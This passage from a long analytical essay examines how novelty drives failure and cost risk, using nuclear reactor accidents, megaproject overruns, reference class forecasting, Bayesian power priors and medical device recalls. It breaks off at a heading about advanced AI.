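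The evidence against new designs is stronger among the experimental and military reactors, which Rose and Sweeting exclude because they want to estimate the risk from ordinary power stations. Fast reactors of all kinds have run for only about 400 reactor-years, and the cores of two American ones, EBR-I in 1955 and Fermi 1 in 1966, partly melted. That is one partial meltdown per 200 reactor-years, about 18 times the rate for power reactors. At Fermi 1, a piece of metal that designers had added late as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of sodium. But both accidents happened when the whole industry was young, and the one at EBR-I occurred during a deliberately risky test, so the design is not the only possible explanation.

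Ott and Marchaterre (1981) tried to measure how quickly such surprises become rarer. They estimated the combined frequency of still unknown accident types, using American accidents in which a design flaw played a part. The estimated frequency fell more than 50-fold between the accidents at EBR-I and Three Mile Island. Reliability growth predicts this pattern, but the estimate depends on just five accidents.

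### What a larger set of accidents can show

Researchers can get more data by including smaller accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed 175 events at nuclear facilities and estimated the cost of each. The rate of events costing more than $20 million has fallen since the 1970s to about 0.003 per reactor per year, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl.

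The decline fits the idea that a young technology is more dangerous. But Wheatley and colleagues measured the rate by calendar year, not by reactor age or design, so they can't tell whether the rate fell because designs improved, operators gained experience or regulators became stricter. In the 2015 preprint, they proposed that future research compare reactor designs.

Uneven reporting may also distort the accident counts. Rose and Sweeting, who used an earlier version of the same data, found 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. They couldn't tell whether American reactors were more dangerous or American records more complete. They also found evidence of learning in these data, but none in a shorter list from the *Guardian* newspaper.

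Fewer accidents don't necessarily mean less total damage. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an event fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the largest events became far more expensive. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. Because the total depends so heavily on two events, an average accident cost for new or old designs would mean very little.

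The same shortage of accidents will make it hard to judge future designs by their safety records. Suppose ten reactors of a new design run for ten years each. Even if they are ten times as likely to melt down as the average power reactor, there is a 76 percent chance that none will during that time.

### How regulators and planners treat first units

Regulators therefore can't rely on a base rate for new reactors the way the FAA does for new rockets. US rules instead set a yes-or-no test of novelty. If a design differs significantly from the water-cooled reactors that the government licensed before 1997, or relies on new ways of keeping the reactor safe, its developer must show that each safety feature works. The developer can do this through analysis, tests, previous experience or a combination of these, or by testing a full prototype. The regulator may impose extra safety conditions on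 a prototype.

Some developers are now trying to take smaller steps. Kairos Power, an American company that plans to cool reactors with molten salt, has built test units without nuclear fuel. In May 2025 it began pouring concrete for the safety-related parts of Hermes, a small demonstration reactor that will not produce electricity.

Reactors that depart further from earlier designs have had similar delays. India began building a sodium-cooled breeder in 2004 and planned to finish it in 2010, but was still loading its fuel in late 2025. TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming slipped from 2028 to at least 2030, partly because Russia had been the only commercial supplier of its fuel. The fuel itself may work, but its supply chain is also new. Other projects never reach construction. In 2023, a group of utilities in the western United States cancelled the first plant from NuScale, a developer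 of small water-cooled reactors, after the plant's estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion.

Planners still expect large savings after the first unit. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario approved four small water-cooled reactors for C$20.9 billion. The budget includes C$6.1 billion for the first reactor and C$1.6 billion for shared facilities. That leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28 percent less than for the first. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimate implies an average saving of only 12 to 18 percent, depending on how their coefficient is interpreted. At that rate, the last three reactors would cost between C$1.8 billion and C$2.9 billion more in total than planned, even if the first stayed on budget.

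## Megaprojects: real precedents and the belief in being unique

Ontario expects its later reactors to be cheaper because builders will be repeating a design. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project planning at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, applies similar reasoning to megaprojects, which cost more than $1 billion. He argues that one-off projects overrun while repeated, standardised ones stay close to budget. He also argues that almost no project is as unusual as its managers think, and that their belief in its uniqueness leads to overruns. If so, some of the trouble that engineers blame on novelty comes from managers ignoring precedents.

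### Overruns by type of project

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares estimated and final costs for 11,011 projects, many of them smaller than megaprojects. The estimates are from the final decision to invest, and the comparison excludes inflation.

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Share over by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
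| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Water | 265 | 20% | 13% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Oil and gas | 116 | 31% | 20% |
| Nuclear decommissioning | 16 | 34% | 25% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Rail stations | 71 | 43% | 24% |
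| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Dams (not hydroelectric) | 21 | 71% | 33% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Only 51 percent of the projects went over budget at all, so a minority with very large overruns pulls up many of these averages.

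Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the ranking by modularity, or how far builders can assemble a project from standard units that barely affect one another. A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, so workers get better with practice, and a fault in one panel doesn't spread to the others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the top four types "modular natives" and report an average overrun of 12 percent for them, compared with 54 percent for everything else.

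This comparison is weaker than it looks. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the same data to pick the four types with the lowest overruns and to test whether those types had lower overruns. In their defence, Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, had already listed all four as examples of repeatable technology. But pipelines, the last type in the modular group, had almost the same overruns as roads, the first type outside it. IT projects make up more than half of the other group, and without them its average overrun falls from 54 to 33 percent.

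The two groups also differ in how quickly extreme overruns become rare. By the fitted curves, modular projects that cost at least four times their estimate are about 16 percent as common as those that cost at least twice their estimate. For other projects, the figure is about 50 percent. When frequency falls that slowly, the average overrun never settles on a stable value, because a larger sample is likely to include an overrun big enough to raise it.

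### Repetition, size or standardisation

In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), Flyvbjerg names modularity, replicability and speed as the keys to success in any large venture. The three usually occur together, and modular projects may also be smaller, so it is hard to tell which factor matters.

Repetition alone does not seem to be enough to prevent cost overruns. Cities have held the Olympic Games for more than a century, but the average overrun was 159 percent for 23 Games since 1968, according to figures in *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), which include an estimate for Paris. Overruns averaged 230 percent up to 1998, fell to 48 percent between 2000 and 2012, and then rose to 173 percent. Each new host nearly always has to start again with a different team. This pattern resembles the finding that reactor costs fell only when the same firm repeated the same design.

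Size probably contributes to overruns too. In a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, plants above 1,561 megawatts were particularly expensive to complete, according to Air Quality News. But size can't be the whole explanation, because fossil-fuel plants can be about as large as nuclear plants, yet they overran by 18 percent on average, while nuclear plants overran by 120 percent. In the same study, solar overruns shrank over time while nuclear and fossil-fuel overruns grew, which fits the idea that builders learn faster from small, repeated units.

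Ansar and Flyvbjerg tried to isolate the effect of repetition by comparing NASA with SpaceX. NASA's costs exceeded estimates by an average of 90 percent across 118 missions, and SpaceX's by 1.1 percent across 16. The comparison is unfair, as they partly acknowledge, because they measured NASA's overruns against its own early estimates and SpaceX's against its contract prices. A company with a fixed-price contract can absorb an overrun without its customer seeing it. Ansar and Flyvbjerg argue that SpaceX could not have stayed solvent if it had underpriced its work tenfold, but that does not rule out much smaller overruns.

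The better evidence for SpaceX's approach is total cost. NASA verified that SpaceX had spent about $390 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, and estimated that doing the same work itself would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion. The difference could be due to SpaceX's management and incentives as well as its reuse of a standard design.

Nobody has yet measured modularity on a scale, so these explanations cannot be separated. Modularity is also different from familiarity. A solar farm with an untested type of cell would be modular but new, while a custom-built road is neither modular nor new.

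### Managers who think their project is unique

In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) studied perceived uniqueness, the degree to which managers believe their project cannot be compared with others. They contacted 365 organisations, and 34 supplied records of 1,365 completed IT projects. The researchers then interviewed the leaders of 219 of these projects, which had cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion.

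Managers rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. A 1 meant that the project was "not unique at all", a 4 that it had a few unique aspects, a 7 that it was unique to some of the people involved, and a 10 that it was one of a kind. Fifty-nine projects, or 27 percent, scored 7 or more.

Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the rating was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). The fitted line predicts that a project rated 1 will finish 6 percent under budget and one rated 10 will finish 38 percent over. The rating leaves most of the variation unexplained, since the reported significance level implies an R-squared of only about 0.05. RAND's cost equation, which combined several measures, had an R-squared of 0.83.

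Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the risk of an extreme overrun, 76 percent or more, at 1 percent for projects rated 1 and 37 percent for those rated 10. Both figures are predictions from a curve fitted to all the projects, and the published coefficients for that curve give about 30 percent instead of 37. But *The Uniqueness Trap*, a 2025 article for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, presents the 37 percent as the share of projects rated 10 that actually had extreme overruns. Only 23 projects were rated 9 or 10, so the true share for those rated 10 is very uncertain.

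The ratings did not predict delays (108 projects) or shortfalls in benefits (38 projects). The samples were small, but the result for delays is a little surprising, because a manager who ignores other projects should misjudge time as well as money.

### Did the projects have precedents?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with 6,219 others in a larger database and found a similar project in the same organisation or industry for each of the 59. Five of the 59 were efforts by banks to comply with new regulations, and each bank had done this kind of work before. Eighteen of the 23 projects rated 9 or 10 were replacements for old computer systems.

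This is good evidence that managers overstate how unusual their projects are. If more than about 5 percent of projects rated this highly had no precedents, a sample of 59 would probably have included at least one.

But Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, which their check cannot show. A correlation can be measured only if both quantities vary. All 59 projects they checked had precedents, so actual uniqueness did not vary among them, and nobody checked the 160 projects with lower ratings. For the same reason, the check can't show whether actual novelty affects cost.

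The test for a precedent was also very easy to pass, because it required only one project of similar scope, even one under way at the same time that had no results to learn from. Every chemical plant in RAND's study would have passed, since companies had built many chemical plants before. Yet the number of new steps in a plant still predicted its output.

Measuring degrees of novelty might have revealed an effect among the IT projects too. Interviewers asked whether each project used innovative technology, which is closer to actual novelty than perceived uniqueness is. This item is not among the strongest correlates of perceived uniqueness and does not appear in the final statistical model. That is weak evidence against an effect of new technology in these projects, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't publish the item's correlation with overruns.

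### Did the belief cause the overruns?

The managers rated their projects after finishing them. Someone whose budget had doubled might well decide the project had been exceptional, in which case the overrun caused the rating. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics cannot rule this out, and say a study would need to follow projects over time to do so.

They still argue that the belief probably came first, partly because the ratings also correlate with unknowns in the design, shifting requirements and complex processing. But they learned about these features by interviewing the project teams, so hindsight could have affected those answers too. Managers who gave high ratings were also more likely to agree that nobody would have built the project if the real costs had been known, as one would expect if bad results had influenced their answers.

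Inexperience is another possible explanation. One manager gave a uniqueness score of 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse program that the company already ran in nearly 1,000 places. The program was new to the Czech Republic, and the manager could not find local developers who knew it. The chief information officer told the manager to consult the experts at headquarters and sent developers to help. The manager was wrong to call the project unique, but the team's inexperience could have raised costs whatever anyone believed. The scale also mixes uniqueness with inexperience, since a 7 describes a project that is new to some of the people working on it.

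In the model's final version, disagreement among stakeholders predicted extreme overruns slightly better than perceived uniqueness did, and all the predictors together accounted for only 14 percent of the variation. *The Uniqueness Trap* therefore goes well beyond the evidence when it claims that, statistically, uniqueness bias "was the cause of the overruns." The results better support treating perceived uniqueness as a modest warning sign. A high score on any novelty rating may also partly reflect the rater's ignorance of similar projects.

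### Forecasting from past projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once planned a textbook with several colleagues, who expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked the most experienced of them how long similar teams had taken. The colleague said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The group carried on and took eight years. The two-year estimate came from what *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the inside view, which forecasts from the details of one's own plan. The outside view starts from what happened to similar projects.

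Reference class forecasting makes the outside view systematic. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable past projects, lists their overruns and adds enough money to the estimate to reach an acceptable level of risk. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, for example, contains cost figures for 128 pressurised-water reactors, which had a median overrun of 47 percent and an average of 95 percent. A new reactor estimated at £10 billion would therefore need a budget of £14.7 billion to have an even chance of staying within it. A more cautious owner could add the percentage that would have covered the overruns of 80 percent of past reactors.

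Reference class forecasting doesn't require anyone to foresee what will go wrong, because past overruns already include the effects of surprises. But choosing the class is difficult for a first-of-a-kind project. No fusion power plant exists, so Britain's STEP programme, which aims to build one, combines records from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). In Flyvbjerg's data, average overruns were 39 percent for rail, 60 percent for aerospace and 120 percent for nuclear power, so the forecast depends heavily on the mix.

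Similarity-based forecasting reduces this problem by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested the outside view on private-equity investments and found that a reference class worked better than a few examples familiar to the decision maker. They also found that similarity-based forecasting predicted film revenues better than regression models did.

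The eight fans from the earlier example show roughly how the weighting works. Suppose the firm plans a fan with two new elements and a tight schedule. Each past model starts with a weight of 1. That weight is halved for each new element more or fewer than two, and halved again if the model's schedule was not tight.

| Model | New elements | Tight schedule | Overrun | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
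| A | 0 | No | 0% | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | No | 10% | 0.125 |
| C | 1 | No | 5% | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | Yes | 25% | 0.5 |
| E | 2 | No | 10% | 0.5 |
| F | 2 | Yes | 30% | 1 |
| G | 3 | Yes | 20% | 0.5 |
| H | 3 | Yes | 40% | 0.5 |

The forecast is the sum of the weighted overruns divided by the total weight of 3.5, which comes to 23 percent. The plain average of all eight overruns is 17.5 percent, and the closest match alone would give 30 percent. If each difference cut the weight to a quarter instead of a half, the forecast would be 26 percent, so the exact rule makes little difference in this case.

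However, the method's forecast doesn't show when a project is unlike any in the data. For a fan with ten new elements, the original rule also predicts an overrun of 26 percent, because a weighted average can't exceed the worst past case. The straight line fitted to these fans earlier would predict about 85 percent. Neither figure is very reliable, since no past fan had more than three new elements. Forecasters should therefore report both the forecast and how similar the closest past cases are to the project.

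### Nuclear decommissioning in Sweden

In 2004 a Swedish official had to decide how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its reactors and storing their waste. Flyvbjerg at first declined to help, because no country had carried out a planned programme of this kind. But the official had noticed that consultants estimated a lower risk of overrun for this work than Flyvbjerg had found for ordinary roads, bridges and railways. Since builders had far more experience with transport projects, the official proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and raising the payments as evidence accumulated. Sweden adopted this approach.

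The average overrun in Flyvbjerg's early transport data was 28 percent. As a rough check, the 2026 database gives averages of 34 percent for nuclear decommissioning and 233 percent for waste storage. The 28 percent minimum was therefore sensible for both, and close to the average for decommissioning, but it would have been far too low as a forecast for storage. The later averages come from only 16 and 25 projects, respectively, and they don't show how Sweden's own costs turned out.

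The official's method is useful because it needs only a ranking. Someone who can't say how risky a new project is may still be confident that it is riskier than a familiar one.

### The dispute over data and causes

In 2018 the construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui dismissed several of Flyvbjerg's findings on transport projects as myths. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied point by point in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

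The critics objected that the original 258 projects were not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed, but argued that the true record was probably worse, since well-managed organisations are more willing to share their data. That is plausible, but selection could also make the record look worse than it is. Some of the data in Flyvbjerg's later database come from auditors' reports, and auditors may be more likely to investigate projects in trouble. Confidentiality agreements often prevent outsiders from checking the data.

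They also disagreed about where to start measuring. The critics preferred to start from the budget at contract signing, which usually gives a smaller overrun than the budget at the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasonably answered that the later budget is right for judging contractors and the earlier one for judging whether decision makers had good information. They added that an earlier study by Love, which measured from the contract, had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects. This undermines the critics' complaint that Flyvbjerg's figure of 86 percent for transport was a myth.

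The dispute over causes is harder to settle. The critics blamed changes in a project's scope and the complexity of the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call these intermediate causes and argue that the root cause is planners' failure to allow for them. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) attribute that failure to honest optimism and to deliberate understatement to win approval. Politicians kept the original budget for the Sydney Opera House low to get the project approved before an election, and it ended up costing 15 times that amount. Planners have also admitted in interviews to lowering cost estimates under political pressure.

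These admissions show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it explains. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue that honest mistakes would produce about as many underruns as overruns, whereas the data show more overruns. But choosing projects with low estimates can produce the same imbalance. Suppose a government will build one of two roads, each of which would really cost $100 million. For each road, honest engineers are equally likely to estimate $80 million or $120 million. If the government picks the road with the lower estimate, that estimate will be $80 million three-quarters of the time, so three-quarters of the roads built this way will overrun even though the engineers are unbiased.

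Novelty would make this effect stronger. In the example, the average overrun is about 15 percent. If the roads were familiar enough for the engineers to be wrong by only $10 million either way, the average overrun would be about 6 percent. Even without delusion or deception, new designs could therefore overrun by more because they are harder to estimate.

Bias and novelty can also both contribute to overruns. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo use RAND's process plants to illustrate planners' optimism, but overruns at those plants also rose with the share of new technology. IPA found that companies add very little contingency for new technology. Novelty may explain which projects run into more trouble, while optimism or politics may explain why their budgets don't allow for it.

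## How much of a predecessor's record carries over

Anyone who forecasts from past cases has to decide how quickly a case loses weight as it becomes less similar to the new one. This decision matters even more when engineers estimate a system's chance of failure from a single predecessor. The carry-over weight, a, is the fraction of the predecessor's record that the engineers count as evidence about the successor. For a predecessor that failed in 2 of 100 uses, a = 1 means treating all 100 uses as if they were the successor's own, and a = 0 means ignoring them.

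The engineers also need a prior, which is how likely they consider each possible failure rate before seeing any data. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. The estimated chance that the successor fails on its first use is then (1 + 2a)/(2 + 100a). Each use of the successor without a failure adds 1 to the denominator.

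| Carry-over weight | Before first use | After 10 clean uses | After 48 clean uses | After 200 clean uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Before the successor's first use, its estimated chance of failure depends almost entirely on the weight given to the predecessor's record. After 48 clean uses, the weight makes no difference, because the successor's own record gives the same 2 percent estimate as the predecessor's. With further clean uses, giving the predecessor's record more weight raises the estimate, because that record includes two failures.

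The 50 percent comes entirely from the uniform prior and is too pessimistic for most systems. Engineers could start from a base rate instead. Wholly new rockets from experienced builders have failed on about 30 percent of first flights. A prior with that average and the same strength gives an estimated failure probability of 30 percent at a = 0, 6.7 percent at a = 0.1 and 2.5 percent at a = 1, so the choice of a still changes the estimate about twelvefold.

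The formula also assumes that the predecessor's failure rate was constant. If both failures came early and engineers then removed their causes, 2 percent is too high for the mature predecessor, but it may still be too low for a successor that starts with new defects.

### Power priors

The formula is a simple case of the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000) for using data from earlier studies. If the failure rate is p, the chance of a particular sequence of 2 failures and 98 successes is p²(1 − p)^98. Raising this to the power a gives p^(2a) × (1 − p)^(98a), as if there had been 2a failures and 98a successes. At a = 0.1, the record counts as 0.2 failures and 9.8 successes.

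In one of Ibrahim and Chen's examples, the conclusion depends on the weight given to earlier data. They combined a trial of an AIDS drug in 183 people with an earlier trial in 823. The 95 percent interval for the drug's effect included zero when the earlier trial had an average weight of 0.26, but not when the average was 0.53, so a reader of the second analysis could conclude that the drug worked. They advise analysts to try several weights instead of relying on one.

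Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the fixed weight that gives the best predictions. For a single failure rate, it is 1/(1 + 2ND), where N is the number of times the predecessor was used and D measures how far apart the two systems' true failure rates are. If the predecessor's rate is p and the successor's is q, then D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The next table applies the formula to a predecessor with a true failure rate of 2 percent.

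| Successor's true failure rate | Best weight for a 100-use record | Uses it counts for | Most that any record could count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 100 | No limit |
| 3% | 0.72 | 72 | 257 |
| 4% | 0.44 | 44 | 79 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 9 | 10 |

The figures are approximate, especially in the last row, but they show that a long record can't make up for a real difference between predecessor and successor. If the successor fails five times as often, even a million uses of the predecessor count for only about as much as ten uses of the successor.

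Engineers who knew the successor's true failure rate wouldn't need the predecessor's record. But Reznik also found that predictions are only slightly worse at twice the best weight, so a rough estimate of the difference between the two systems' failure rates is enough. A novelty measure could be useful if it predicted that difference even to within a factor of two or so.

### Learning the weight from many pairs

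Statisticians can also estimate the weight from the data, but this works poorly with a single pair of systems. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that for a common family of models, the estimated weight tends to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and doesn't reach one even when they agree fully. Reznik argues that the fall to zero is correct, because the weight shrinks as the old record grows, and the number of uses the record counts for levels off. *Bayesian analysis using power priors* reports that in large, complicated problems the estimated weight often discounts old data more than analysts want, and suggests considering a fixed weight based on expert opinion. In any case, a successor that has never operated has no data to compare with its predecessor's.

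The weight therefore has to come from other systems. A hierarchical model assumes that each system in a family has its own true failure rate, and that these rates vary around a family average. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, showed that such a model implies a particular carry-over weight:

a = 1/(1 + 2Nτ²/σ²)

- N is the number of observations in the old record.
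- τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across the family.
- σ² is the variance of a single observation, which is about 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for a failure rate of 2 percent.

The derivation assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide for failures and successes. If the true failure rates in a family typically differ from the average by 1 percentage point, a 100-use record should get a weight of about 0.5. The weight falls to 0.2 at 2 points and 0.04 at 5 points.

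This suggests how a novelty measure could supply the weight. Researchers would collect pairs of predecessors and successors, score how new each successor was, and calculate how much the failure rates differed at each level of novelty. They would need many pairs, because even if they knew every failure rate exactly, an estimate of τ² from five systems would typically be wrong by about 70 percent, and one from 50 systems by about 20 percent. Littlewood and Wright (1995) point out in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* that engineers usually have a great deal of data about a few products instead.

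None of the studies of plants, rockets or spacecraft described above provides such a set of pairs. The launch regulator's similarity weights and NASA's credits for flown parts both depend on the analyst's judgement.

Littlewood and Wright's model also assumes that the two products are similar, meaning that an engineer who had seen neither in operation would have no opinion about which was more reliable. First-of-a-kind systems often violate this assumption. Most engineers, for example, would expect a proven rocket to be more reliable than a new one. *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems* (Johnson, Moosman and Cotter, 2005) partly addresses this by adding an index that separates experienced manufacturers from inexperienced ones. A novelty score could be added in the same way if there were data to fit it.

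### Software replaced by a better version

Some safety rules count a predecessor's record either in full or not at all. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that a widely used standard for safety electronics accepts a record of past use only if the new system and its conditions of use are identical to the old ones. They think this is too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable.

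*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what engineers may claim about new software, such as a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, when they believe it is at least as good as the old. The engineers state only how sure they are that the old software's chance of failure is below some limit and how sure they are that the new software is no worse. The method then finds the highest average chance of failure for the new software that fits those beliefs.

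Suppose the engineers are 99 percent sure that the old software fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90 percent sure that the new software is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is then at most 11 percent. If both are right, the new software also fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but if either is wrong, the engineers have ruled nothing out and it might fail every time. In the worst case, the new software's overall chance of failing on each use is therefore 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 11 percent. Almost all of that comes from the 10 percent doubt about whether the new software is at least as reliable as the old.

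A few tests rule out the most extreme possibility, because software that always fails would fail the first test. After ten tests without a failure, the worst case falls to about 0.5 percent, and after 1,000 it is close to 0.1 percent. It cannot fall below 0.1 percent however many tests the new software passes, because the engineers have said only that the old software's failure rate is below 0.1 percent and that the new software's is no worse. Both rates could be just below 0.1 percent.

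To claim more, the engineers have to say more about the old software. In another example, they give a probability for every possible failure rate of the old software, with an average of about 1,000 failures per million uses. The table shows the resulting estimates for the new software. The second column comes from reusing the old software's probabilities as the prior for the new one. The other two are Littlewood and colleagues' worst cases.

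| Clean tests of new software | Failures per million: old probabilities reused | Worst case if certain it is no worse | Worst case if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

The 10 percent doubt again keeps the figure from falling below about 86 failures per million. In the worst case, the doubt applies exactly where the old software was most reliable, which rules out both versions being excellent.

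Surprisingly, reusing the old probabilities is too optimistic even for engineers who are certain that the new software is no worse than the old. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst case is about three times as high as the reused probabilities imply. Tests would quickly expose a copy of bad old software, but a slightly improved version could pass many more tests and still be fairly bad.

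Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case estimates may be too cautious to use directly. The estimates are more useful for checking how much confidence is needed to support an optimistic claim. That confidence is hard to justify. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made systems worse, but according to the 2020 study, there was no known real case in which anyone had put a number on it. The mathematics also applies when unchanged software is used in a new setting that engineers believe is no harsher, as they mistakenly believed before the first Ariane 5 launch.

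### Inherited faults in medical devices

A high carry-over weight lowers a successor's estimated chance of failure only if the predecessor's record is good. If the predecessor had failed in 20 of 100 uses, full weight would give the successor a 21 percent chance of failure, no matter how little had changed.

American medical devices provide a large set of predecessors and successors. Under the 510(k) procedure, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most new devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale. Manufacturers can legally cite a recalled device as the predecessor.

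*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for faults that are likely to injure or kill. Of the 127 devices whose predecessors the researchers could identify, 56 (44 percent) had cited a predecessor with a Class I recall of its own. Later devices that cited a recalled predecessor were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices that did not (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

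Inherited design faults are a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. A careless manufacturer may produce both devices, or one faulty component may cause both recalls. RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, quoted an expert who objected that a recall can also result from a change made after clearance. The FDA often couldn't have acted on a predecessor's recall, because only about a quarter of those recalls came before it cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*.

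A second study in the same issue, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), considered only predictors that could have been known at clearance. It used software to identify the predecessors of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 percent of the devices had had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. The probability of such a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predecessors had three or more ongoing recalls at clearance (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8).

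This is an increase of about 80 percent, far less than the 6.4-fold difference in the other study. The two studies count different recalls, and the smaller figure is the better guide to what a regulator could predict. Only 0.8 percent of devices had predecessors with that many ongoing recalls, so even if the whole effect is causal, it accounts for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

Everhart and colleagues also tested how dissimilar each device was to its predecessors, which is close to a measure of novelty, but they do not include it among the associations they highlight. Devices that cited more predecessors had slightly more recalls. This might reflect novelty, since combining features of several predecessors produces a new arrangement, but it might also reflect complexity.

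The two *JAMA* studies cover only the 510(k) procedure. The riskiest devices can't rely on equivalence and need full approval, usually with clinical trials. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 32 percent of fully approved devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6 percent of 510(k) devices. This fits the idea that novelty is risky, but the fully approved group includes many implants and life-support machines, which would be more dangerous even with old designs.

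Equivalence can also weaken over a chain of devices. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes back through 771 links to earlier devices. If a record kept 80 percent of its weight at each step, the original record would count for 33 percent after five steps and 11 percent after ten. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* warns that the FDA has cleared greatly altered devices through such chains. The European space standard forbids them.

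### When nothing has failed yet

Records with no failures are the hardest to interpret. Littlewood and Wright cite a rule that a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. Such evidence is far too weak to show that a flight computer will fail less than once in a billion hours, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

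In Littlewood and Wright's calculations, failure-free records from earlier products help only modestly. Such records put an upper limit on the products' failure rates but don't show how much the rates differ below it. Ten products that each complete 1,000 uses without failing might all have a failure rate of one in a million, or some might fail once in 5,000 uses. A hierarchical model therefore has very little information for estimating the carry-over weight.

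A clean record can be very weak evidence if the system has changed. Suppose the predecessor's true failure rate was 1 in 10,000 uses and a change has raised the rate to 1 in 100. The old record should then count for at most about 53 uses by Reznik's formula, even if the predecessor completed a million.

A successor's early record may not show how its performance differs from its predecessor's. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk medical devices whose main trials typically lasted six to nine months. Serious problems often appeared only after more patients had used the devices for longer.

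Suppose a predecessor completed 10,000 uses without a failure and its modified successor has completed 20. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the successor's estimated chance of failing on its next use is about 0.01 percent if the predecessor's uses count fully, and 4.5 percent, roughly 450 times as high, if they don't count at all. The successor's 20 uses do little to show which estimate is closer to the truth, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time would complete 20 uses without a failure 82 percent of the time.

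## The argument that advanced AI is a first attempt, and the replies

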